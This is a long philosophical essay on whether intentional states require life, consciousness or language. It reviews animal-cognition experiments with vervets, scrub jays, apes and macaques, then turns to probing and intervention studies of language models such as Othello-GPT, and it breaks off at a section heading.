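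Searle compares a computer simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. A commenter in the forum discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds. Rain requires water, whereas addition requires only the right relation between inputs and outputs. Seth accepts this distinction. The comparison therefore helps Searle only if we already have reason to think that believing is more like raining than adding.

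### Does the system have to be alive?

Living cells constantly rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself, and a computer doesn't make itself either.

Varela and other *enactivists*, who explain minds by the way living things act in their surroundings, think that self-production explains why anything matters to an organism. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it succeeds by a standard that comes from its own way of life. The vending machine that accepts quarters has no such standard, since what counts as an error depends on what its owners want. Life might therefore give structural theories the measure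 of success they need, one that depends neither on anyone else's purposes nor on a long history.

This account of goals is attractive, but a system can have goals without representing anything. An oak tree also keeps itself going, but Burge would say that describing it as representing its surroundings explains nothing. The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further. They argue that content arises only with shared practices such as language, so being alive and responding to its surroundings doesn't give a simple organism content.

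It is also hard to show that life is *necessary*. If selection or training can set a standard of success, as historical theories claim, a system doesn't need to rebuild itself to have one. People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, and a hunger striker's political beliefs are still about politics even though acting on them may kill her. An enactivist could answer that only living things can acquire such goals, but this needs an argument.

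In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For instance, a robot that recharged itself and replaced its own worn parts would share some of them. If those properties are what matter, a non-living system that had them would meet the requirement.

### Does the system have to be conscious?

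By 1990 Searle was arguing that intentional states depend on consciousness. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defends the *connection principle*, that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. His argument begins with the *aspectual shape* of a thought, which is the particular way the person thinks of its object. The man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister, for example, thinks of him as Jones and not as the Mad Strangler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) summarises the argument roughly as follows:

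1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So all intentional states are either conscious or dispositions to have conscious states.

The second premise is doubtful. Searle thinks that without consciousness, no facts about a person's brain or behaviour could determine how they think of something. But the brother would presumably book a church if he heard that Jones had proposed, and ring the police if he heard that the Mad Strangler had. A conceptual role theorist can say the two thoughts differ in aspectual shape because they play these different roles. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle has built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape, and that the argument fails on a more neutral notion.

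Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel, and Angela Mendelovici defend versions of the *phenomenal intentionality theory*. On this theory, some states have their content because of what it is like to be in them, and any other intentional states get their content at least partly from those. Horgan and Tienson give the example of seeing a red pen on a table. The red appears as the colour of an object at a certain place in the room, so they think nobody could have exactly this experience without representing such an object. They argue that two creatures with the same experiences throughout their lives would share many perceptual contents, therefore many beliefs about what they perceive, and therefore many other beliefs.

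The later steps assume that thoughts have a feel of their own as well as a content. Horgan and Tienson ask readers to take "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about going to see relatives and then as a remark about relatives who come to stay. They think that understanding the sentence feels different each time, although the words are the same. Robert Wilson replied with an experiment on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president, and pictured one of Bush's speeches on television. After a short break he had the same thought again, and noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like in his experience. Defenders can say that different feelings could each fix the same content, but a thought with no distinctive feeling would be harder for them to explain.

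Defenders of the theory also argue that only consciousness can make content determinate. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to see which physical facts could make a thought about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. The dispute over the toad's detector has the same form. Defenders say that the thought about rabbits feels different from the thought about rabbit parts, and that this determines which one a person is having. But if all the physical facts together leave content undetermined and consciousness determines it, consciousness can't be physical. Adam Pautz objects to the argument partly for this reason, and anyone who thinks that the mind is physical will want to reject it.

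Unconscious beliefs are a problem for all these views. Most people believe that monkeys like bananas, even when they aren't thinking about monkeys. Searle explains such a belief as a disposition to have a conscious thought with that content, whereas Mendelovici denies that it is an intentional state at all. Christopher Peacocke discusses an objection to Searle's explanation. A man might sincerely deny being sexist and have egalitarian conscious thoughts, but treat women as less able than men. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, although he is disposed to have conscious thoughts with the opposite content.

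Cognitive scientists also use the term "representation" for many states that can't become conscious, such as those in early visual processing. Searle thinks this is a mistake, and that these states are only neural mechanisms that are useful to the organism. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, replied that few cognitive scientists care whether these states count as "mental". Mendelovici likewise points out that her view is compatible with much of cognitive science. Both sides agree that these states track things in the world, help produce behaviour and have no feel, and that it can be useful to treat them as representations. The disagreement therefore seems to be partly about which of these states deserve to be called intentional.

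Kriegel's version implies that a chatbot that experienced nothing might still have intentional states, though only derived ones. On his view, a state that isn't conscious has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other relevant facts, would attribute that content to it. The content therefore depends on the interpreter's consciousness. Searle's view rules out intentional states in such a chatbot. Kriegel quotes Searle's 1992 claim that a being must be capable of conscious intentional states to have any intentional states at all.

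### How could we tell?

Searle accepts that it would be rational to attribute intentional states to a robot that behaved just like a person, if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would stop once we learned that a program explained its behaviour. He says we attribute intentional states to apes, monkeys and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see from their eyes, noses and skin that they are made of similar stuff to us.

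On views like his, animals qualify much more easily than machines. Ewert's toads are alive and have neurons, so they meet the life requirement and come closer than any ordinary computer to meeting the material one. Even if a language model behaved exactly like a person and shared the functional organisation of a human brain, that wouldn't settle whether it qualified. Nor would its reports of having experiences, because it learned to talk from people who were describing theirs.

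But similarity to humans is evidence only if it is in a relevant respect, and having skin presumably isn't one. Jellyfish may have the power to produce intentional states if networks of neurons in general have it, but toads lack it if it requires a cerebral cortex like a mammal's. Until someone says which causal powers matter, the material requirement leaves the status of many animals almost as uncertain as that of machines.

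Searle's comparison with photosynthesis also breaks down here. Chemists can find out whether a new substance carries out photosynthesis by checking whether it uses light to make sugar. Intentional states have no comparable product to measure, because Searle denies that the right behaviour and organisation are enough and proposes no other test. Replacing someone's neurons would not settle whether the material matters. Suppose surgeons replaced some of Maria's neurons and she could no longer recognise faces. A functionalist would also expect her to lose something, because the new parts would have failed to do what the neurons did. If she carried on exactly as before, a defender of the material requirement could say that some of her states had lost their content without anyone noticing.

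Seth describes a more promising test, which measures how well a system's large-scale activity predicts what it will do next and whether adding finer physical details improves the prediction. In a working computer the details add nothing, because engineers design it that way. The more that predictions about the brain required facts about its chemistry as well as its patterns of firing, the more reason there would be to think that the chemistry matters. To apply the result to content, researchers would still have to explain why a detail that affects behaviour also affects what a state is about.

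The consciousness requirement is easier to test in people, because they can usually report what they are aware of. If experiments showed that people could combine several facts they had never consciously perceived and use the conclusion in an unfamiliar task, some of their unconscious states would function much like beliefs. Searle could still say that those states have content because they could have become conscious, so the strongest evidence against the requirement would be states that function this way but can't become conscious. If researchers found no such states, that would support a link between belief and consciousness in humans. It would not show that the link holds in other systems, and checking that would require an independent way to tell whether a toad or a language model is conscious.

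## What have experiments shown about intentional states in animals?

Most researchers who study animal minds leave consciousness aside and ask whether animals act on beliefs and desires. David Hume thought it was obvious that they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he argued that because animals behave much as people do, they must form similar associations among ideas. But an association between two ideas is not yet a belief, because it does not represent anything as being the case. Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich later argued that even very good experiments could not show that animals have beliefs.

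### Does belief require language?

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson saw no good way to answer questions such as whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He also doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

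This makes an animal's beliefs hard to identify, but it doesn't show that the animal has none. Davidson's main argument, which he began in *Thought and Talk* (1975), goes further:

1. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson defended the first premise by appealing to surprise. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, and then finds the pocket empty. He thought that to be surprised, the person has to notice that their belief was false, and so needs the concept of belief.

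Davidson defended the second premise by arguing that we get the idea of a mistake from other people. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can see that this reaction doesn't fit. A lone monkey could make the same mistake, and suffer for it, without thinking that it had made one. Davidson concluded that only creatures that communicate in language can grasp that the world may differ from what they take it to be.

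Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, replies that nothing in this story requires speech, since the monkeys could learn from each other's actions. She also asks what having "the concept of belief" involves. If it means understanding that someone else's belief is false, most children fail the standard tests until about age four. Yet a two-year-old can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed, and few people would deny that she has beliefs. Some researchers think infants pass simpler tests before they can talk, but if they are right, the concept doesn't require language.

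The concept might instead require only a sense that things can turn out differently than one thought. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies takes these results as evidence of surprise without language. But a long look could mean only that the scene didn't match what the infant's visual system had predicted, and by surprise Davidson meant recognizing that one had been wrong.

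Davidson's first premise is doubtful because it seems possible to believe there is a lion in the grass without being able to think about one's beliefs. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock also finds this part of the argument unconvincing, though he thinks Davidson's other points show how far thought depends on language. Glock concludes that animals can have simple thoughts.

Chimpanzees can at least respond sensibly to evidence that they chose wrongly. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) let chimpanzees look for a reward in one of two boxes. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* describes the procedure. In one condition, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and chose a box. It then saw the reward in the other box through a glass pane and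 could choose again. In another, the clues came in the opposite order. The 15 chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker, so they were not simply following the latest clue.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees weigh pieces of evidence reflectively. A simpler possibility is that each clue makes a box more appealing by some amount and the chimpanzee picks the more appealing box. *Animal Belief* (2000) requires a believer to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, which neither explanation requires. The experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees can do this. But a state that lasts, guides choices and changes in response to better evidence has much of what we ordinarily expect of a belief.

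### Can we say what a dog believes?

Stich's argument in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) is about our ability to describe animals' beliefs. In his example, a dog called Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at that spot. We might say that Fido believes a meaty bone is buried in the yard. But he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body, and a plastic bone with the right flavour would fool him. If a person were this ignorant about bones, and could never learn better, we wouldn't say that he had any beliefs about them.

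The philosopher David Armstrong thought we could say exactly what a dog believes if we knew enough about dogs. Stich argues that we couldn't, even if psychologists had listed every combination of shape, texture and chemistry that a dog, Fido, treats as a bone. Fido knows no geometry or chemistry, so we couldn't say he believes that an object with those properties is in front of him. According to Stich, this is because we can state what someone believes only if they share a large network of our own beliefs, and Fido doesn't.

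Stich does not conclude that Fido has no beliefs. Fido's states may work like beliefs, since perception produces them and they combine with desires to cause behaviour. But Stich thinks our ordinary concept of belief requires both this role and a content we can specify, and doesn't tell us what to say when a state has only the role. He therefore thinks that whether animals have beliefs has no answer, however much we learn about them. He also thinks states whose content we can't specify are neither true nor false.

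That last step seems wrong. If someone has secretly moved the bone to the garage, it is not where Fido is digging, whether he represents it as a bone, as something good to chew, or in a way that no English word captures. So we can know that he is mistaken without being able to put his belief into words. A map can also be wrong without containing any sentences. Stich himself points out that we might be unable to state the beliefs of a scientist from the distant future, and it would be odd to conclude that none of her theories could be true.

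In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, Hutto (2013) accepts more of Stich's view. He argues that the basic beliefs of people and animals are attitudes towards situations that don't represent those situations as being one way or another. In his view, only language makes true or false beliefs possible. Hutto can say that Fido's digging fails, but he can less easily say that it fails because Fido is wrong about where the bone is, which seems the obvious explanation.

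### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. To test whether monkeys respond to the calls themselves rather than to the predators, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predators were around. In their 1980 report, which Papineau quotes, monkeys responded to leopard calls by running into trees, to eagle calls by looking up and to snake calls by looking down. The three calls still produced different responses when the researchers varied the length and loudness of the recordings, so the calls don't seem to express only different amounts of fear.

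These results fit Millikan's theory especially well because the calls have a clear producer and a clear consumer. The theory also explains how young vervets can misuse the calls. Adults gave eagle alarms mainly to martial eagles, but infants gave them to many kinds of birds, most of them harmless. On Millikan's theory, the call means "eagle" whatever sets it off, so infants who gave it to other birds were making mistakes. They made fewer of these mistakes as they grew up.

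Later experiments tested whether monkeys classify calls by their sound or by what they indicate. Vervets have two quite different-sounding calls for the approach of another vervet group. In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth played a recording of one monkey's first call until the other monkeys took little notice of it. The listeners then took little notice of the same monkey's second call too. When the researchers did the same with eagle and leopard alarms, monkeys that had lost interest in one alarm still responded to the other. A structural theory requires relations like these among a hearer's responses.

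Tabitha Price and colleagues reported in 2015 that vervets also give some of their alarm calls during aggressive encounters, so hearers probably have to take the context into account. In a 2019 study, Franziska Wegdell, Kurt Hammerschmidt and Julia Fischer flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets in West Africa. The monkeys gave calls very similar to the vervets' eagle alarm, and soon learned to scan the sky when they heard the drone. Evolution may largely fix which calls the monkeys make, but they can quickly learn to treat new sounds as warnings.

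None of this shows what the caller believes or wants. A monkey that calls may want the others to know about the eagle, may want them to move, or may just be frightened. In *Reading minds in behaviour*, Bennett imagines a stranger explanation, that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat the eagle and thought screaming would make it fall dead. As with the umbrella left at home, many different pairs of beliefs and desires would explain the same action. Bennett proposes attributing only beliefs that fit what the animal can detect, and desires that stay fairly constant over time.

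In 1990 Cheney and Seyfarth directly tested whether monkeys call in order to inform others, and the result was negative. They let macaque mothers see food or a threatening person. The mothers called no more often when their offspring knew nothing about it than when their offspring had seen it too. A call can therefore have content that matters to its hearers even if the caller has no thoughts about what the hearers know.

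### What scrub jays remember

Birds that hide food offer a good test of whether an animal has lasting states that combine as beliefs do, because they may come back for it days later. Western scrub jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson first let one group of jays learn that hidden worms were still good after 4 hours but rotten after 124.

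Each jay then hid one of the two foods in one side of a tray of sand. It hid the other food in the other side 120 hours later, and after 4 more hours it could search the tray. By then the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the jay had hidden first. So that the jays couldn't find food by smell, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand before the test.

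The jays searched mainly on the worm side when the worms would still have been fresh, and mainly on the peanut side when the worms would have rotted. For a second group of jays, the researchers had always replaced old worms with fresh ones, and these birds still preferred the worm side even after 124 hours. The first group's switch to peanuts therefore depended on what it had learned about worms, rather than on forgetting where the older worms were.

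A jay might still have followed a simple rule, such as avoiding worms when its memory of hiding them had faded. A 2003 experiment by Clayton, Kara Shirley Yu and Dickinson makes this less likely. After hiding food, the jays learned that one kind went bad sooner than they had previously found. When they next searched, they avoided that food if it was old enough to have rotted. They did not know this when they hid the food, so they must have combined their memory of the hiding places with what they learned later. Clayton and Dickinson also found in 1999 that jays that had just eaten their fill of one food looked for hidden stores of another.

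These birds come much closer to having beliefs than the toad does. Their memories affect what they do only in combination with what else they have learned and what they want, which is the kind of role that conceptual role semantics and interpretationism require. The jays were also wrong about the tray, which no longer held any food. The results fit historical theories too, because natural selection presumably favoured these memories for helping jays find their food again.

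Human episodic memory involves consciously reliving an event, and the experiments can't show that jays do this. Clayton and Dickinson therefore called the jays' memory "episodic-like", and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses the term as an example of describing a mental state without assuming it is conscious. Someone who thinks content requires consciousness will want more evidence. Researchers have since found similar memory for what, where and when in magpies and rats. In a 2005 test, however, rhesus monkeys remembered what food they had found and where, but not when.

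### Do apes expect others to act on false beliefs?

On Davidson's view, the most important question is whether animals can think about beliefs. For a long time, apes failed every test of whether they understand that others can be wrong. In those tests, they had to choose where to search for food. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, instead recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching videos.

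In one video, a man watched a person in an ape costume, called King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. In one condition, the man saw King Kong move to the other haystack and then went out through a door, after which King Kong ran away. In the other condition, King Kong moved to the other haystack only after the man had gone, and then left. In both conditions, the man came back and walked towards a point midway between the haystacks. If the apes watching the video expected him to act on his false belief, they should have looked first at the haystack where he had last seen King Kong. The second experiment had the same design, but the man was looking for a stone that King Kong had stolen and put in one of two boxes.

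| | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where the man wrongly thought it was | Looked first at the other place | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.098 |
| Boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 | 5 | 0.016 |

The haystack result alone is weak, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. But when Krupenye and colleagues combined the results of the 29 apes that were in both experiments, the preference for the expected place was clear. The two conditions also ruled out some simple strategies, such as looking at the last place the object had been.

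Cecilia Heyes suggested that the movements on the screen had drawn the apes' attention to one side, whether or not they thought about the man's beliefs. The researchers then replaced the man with inanimate objects. The apes watched closely but made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for either place, which counts against her suggestion. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reported that apes also behaved differently towards a person trying to open an empty box, depending on whether the person knew that the object had been moved out of it.

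Results with children and monkeys have been less encouraging. The ape test copied one that researchers had designed for two-year-olds, and later attempts to replicate the original failed in groups of 48 and 78 young children. In three experiments with 419 rhesus monkeys, the monkeys did not predict what a person with a false belief would do, though they succeeded on a closely matched task. The failures with children don't refute the ape results, but if people's first looks often don't reflect what someone else believes, an ape's first look is a less reliable sign of what the ape thinks about another's beliefs.

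### The logical problem

Even if the ape results are sound, two explanations make the same prediction about where the apes will look. An ape may see the man watch King Kong hide, conclude that he believes King Kong is there, and so expect him to go there. Or the ape may follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

Daniel Povinelli argued that this difficulty affects all the usual experiments on whether animals understand minds. Nobody can observe another's mental state directly, so an animal that attributes one has to rely on something it can observe, such as which way a person is facing. One animal might use that cue to work out what the person sees and then predict what the person will do, but another could make the same prediction directly from the cue. A sceptic can therefore match every explanation in which the animal attributes a mental state with one in which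 it responds only to the cue. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the *logical problem*.

Defenders of mindreading, the attribution of mental states to others, can point to the variety of the evidence. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee usually hurried ahead to that bucket. If a walkie-talkie had just made a noise in the same direction, it stayed put longer, presumably because it thought the person was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. A rule about behaviour could also explain this, but each new result needs another rule, while a single assumption about goals explains many results. This is a good reason to prefer the mindreading explanation if it really is simpler overall, but sceptics reply that a large memory for how others behave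 may explain the results without that assumption.

The logical problem concerns whether apes think about other minds, and doesn't cast the same doubt on whether they have beliefs of their own. An ape that uses the rule still has to remember where the man last saw King Kong, keep this separate from its own knowledge that King Kong has gone, and form an expectation about what the man will do. The sceptic therefore still attributes several intentional states to the ape. Only someone who agrees with Davidson that belief requires the concept of belief must settle the dispute about mindreading before deciding whether apes believe anything.

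### Can an ape use its own experience?

In 1998, Heyes proposed an experiment to get around the logical problem. An animal looks through a new kind of goggles, learns whether it can see through them, and then meets someone else wearing them. It has never seen others wearing the goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how wearers behave. If it can predict what the wearer will do, it may be using its own experience to work out what the wearer sees.

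In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) did this with barriers instead of goggles. They showed 47 apes a white cloth barrier. It was translucent close up for 24 of them and opaque for the other 23, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video. In the video, a man saw King Kong put an object in one of two boxes, then hid behind a barrier. King Kong moved the object to the other box, took it out again and left with it. The man then reached towards a point between the boxes.

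The apes' first looks did not differ between the two groups. The researchers also measured how long each ape looked at each box, and calculated:

score = (time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looked at the original box for two seconds and the other for one would score 0.33. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box. The 13 who had found the barrier opaque looked significantly longer at the original box, where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. The 17 who had found it translucent had no clear preference, as we would expect if they thought the man had seen King Kong take the object away.

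Because both groups watched the same video, a rule based only on the man's visible behaviour can't explain the difference between them. But an ape could have learned that one barrier blocks lines of sight and the other doesn't, and applied the rule that people look for things where they last had a clear line of sight to them. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but cite a study by Lurz and others as evidence against it. That study used mirrors to separate what a person could see from the direction of the person's gaze.

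As the sceptic's rule takes more into account, it differs less from an understanding of seeing. An ape has a good practical grasp of what it is for someone to see something if it works out from its own experience which things block others' view and uses this to predict their searches. It might still not think of seeing as an inner experience, but many human judgements about what a driver or a goalkeeper can see don't seem to require that either.

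Researchers also disagree about whether the apes track beliefs or something simpler. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that people have a quick, inflexible system that records where someone last encountered an object, as well as a slower one for reasoning about beliefs. The quick system would be enough to pass the tests with haystacks and boxes, but not tests involving mistakes about identity. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a woman who has seen each side separately thinks there are two toys. To predict what she will do, an ape would have to represent how she thinks of the toy as well as where she last saw it. Kano and colleagues say apes still need to pass a test of this kind.

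The first-look result is another reason for caution. In 2016 the apes' first looks supported the hypothesis, but in 2019 only their looking times did. The researchers had planned to examine both measures, and looking times have given more consistent results in studies of humans. But only 13 apes in the successful group looked at the boxes, and most of the apes in the study had taken part in the earlier experiments. A larger study by another team, with apes that had never seen such videos, would be much better evidence.

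### What ancestry and the brain add

Shared ancestry is a reason to explain similar behaviour in similar ways. Stich makes this point in the part of his article that defends animal beliefs. We explain a man's trip to the fridge by saying that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside. It would be surprising if we needed a completely different kind of explanation for a dog that sees its owner put a bone away and later goes to get it. The last common ancestor of humans and the other great apes lived at least 13 million years ago, and Krupenye and colleagues suggest that it may already have had some understanding of false beliefs.

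Povinelli draws a different conclusion from this shared ancestry. He thinks our ancestors followed each other's gaze and competed over food long before any of them could think about minds, and that humans later gained a new way to understand these old habits. If so, people and chimpanzees may behave alike because of a mechanism that doesn't involve thinking about minds in either species. The argument from ancestry is therefore stronger for ordinary beliefs about where food is, which are useful to almost any mobile animal, than for beliefs about beliefs. It also gives little direct support in the case of jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago. Their memory for hidden food probably evolved separately from ours, so the evidence for it has to come from studying jays.

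Brain studies can sometimes distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others' False-Belief-Driven Actions*, found that macaques, like the apes, tended to look where a mistaken person would search. They had genetically altered neurons in a region at the front of the monkeys' brains so that a drug could silence them. In people, this region is active when they think about others' beliefs. When the researchers gave the monkeys the drug, the bias disappeared, but the monkeys could still follow objects by sight and from memory.

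This makes it unlikely that the bias came from general attention or memory alone, and it suggests that macaques and humans use some of the same mechanisms. The result doesn't solve the logical problem, because the same region could instead store a rule about where people search. It is also hard to reconcile with the failures of the 419 rhesus monkeys, although the species and methods differed.

*The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction error* (2025) reports single-neuron recordings in which some neurons in this region respond to the difference between the reward another monkey gets and the expected reward, while others do this for the recorded monkey's own rewards. A monkey therefore seems to track another's rewards separately from its own. But the expectation could be the recorded monkey's prediction of what its partner will get, rather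 than a representation of what the partner expects.

To find out, researchers could let only one of the two monkeys know that a large reward is coming. If the neurons reflected the uninformed monkey's expectation, they would carry information about that monkey's state of mind. Researchers could then test whether the brain uses this information by changing the neurons' activity to match a different expectation. If this changed what the monkey predicted its partner would do, the evidence would be much stronger than evidence from any pattern of looks.

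## What have researchers found inside language models?

Researchers routinely change a language model's internal activity to match a particular expectation, which would be hard to do with a monkey's neurons. They have used such experiments to look for states that represent grammar, board games and maps, and for states that work like beliefs.

### From a probe to an error

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about a subject's grammatical number, but the model might never use it. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the activations. Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Changing the information reveals more than erasing it. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model given "I ate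 these" assigns "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the internal state that supposedly represents number from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the state affects the output as expected if it represents number.

Errors are harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", the probe reads "singular", and shifting the activations towards "plural" corrects the verb. The model seems to have misrepresented the keys as singular, but the state may instead represent the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet". In that case the state was correct, and the model went wrong only in using it to choose the verb. Both interpretations predict the same probe reading and the same effect of shifting the activations.

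Testing other sentences would help. If the state nearly always matches the subject, even when another noun is closer, it is probably not about the nearest noun. Researchers would still need a reason to count the exceptions as errors rather than as part of what the state represents, which is the disjunction problem again. A historical theory can give the reason that training presumably strengthened the state because it matched the subject, which determines the verb's form in most human writing. Measuring the activations alone could not supply that reason.

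### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, so working out what the board looks like from a list of moves requires keeping track of these changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The model received only labels for the squares, with no information about the board or the rules. Its most probable next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterward.

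The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time, and the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could succeed even if the network didn't track the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from that list using the rules. The result for the untrained network counts against this, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, but an intervention is a more direct test.

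Suppose a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square. The player can move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If that disc were the player's own, the move would trap nothing in that row. Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc altered in this way. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it left out, judging legality by the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

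These results are strong evidence that the network uses the states the probe found. Memorised games can't explain correct predictions for impossible boards. The edits also did more than make one move more likely, since changing a single disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board.

A linear probe, which only calculates weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% in the original study, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a more complicated way. Their probes classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. These probes were more than 99% accurate, and the researchers could change a disc's owner in the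 network's representation by adding a vector to the activations.

The failure of the first linear probes shows that researchers can get a negative result even when the information is there, if they look for it under the wrong description. In the later, successful probes, the reading for a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn, although the disc stays the same, so the state seems to represent whose disc it is rather than its colour. "Mine" is the researchers' label and doesn't imply that the network has any idea of itself.

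### One picture of the board, or many small rules?

Othello-GPT seems to rely on many rules that each concern a few squares, whereas a person who knows Othello applies the same rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that follows one of these narrow rules. If the last move was to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

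Singh and colleagues found that simple rules about the board closely predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They also disabled neurons whose rules implied that a move was legal along one line. Away from the centre of the board, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when the move was legal along a different line. The neurons therefore seem to do what their rules describe, but the network must have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues noticed a sign of this in the second half of games, when the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a shortcut is good enough when few squares are empty.

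Millière and Buckner take such findings to suggest that Othello-GPT has no single, globally consistent procedure for representing the board. That seems right, but the network could still represent the board, just as someone who works out a long multiplication using dozens of separate facts memorised from the times tables still gets an answer about numbers.

More recent work has found further structure in the representation. A linear probe treats the board as 192 separate facts, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that combines one vector for each square with one for each state. It was 99% accurate with 58% as many adjustable numbers as the linear probe. Edits based on it produced almost no errors, even when the researchers changed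 several squares at once. They designed the probe to have this form, so its success doesn't prove that the network builds its representation in the same way, but a probe this small would not have fitted 192 unrelated facts so well.

The representation isn't tied to particular tokens either. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games. In one pair, the games had the same rules, but one used scrambled tokens for the squares. When the researchers applied one fixed rotation to the activations from the normal game, the network could predict the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. In another pair, the rules differed, but the researchers could use probes trained on one game to edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as with probes trained on that other game.

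Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, followed up on Othello-GPT by training seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board. But the training data matter. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recall an earlier finding about a version of Othello-GPT trained on only about 140,000 championship games. That network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones caused it to go on to produce mostly invalid games.

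### Maps of the world, and a map of Manhattan

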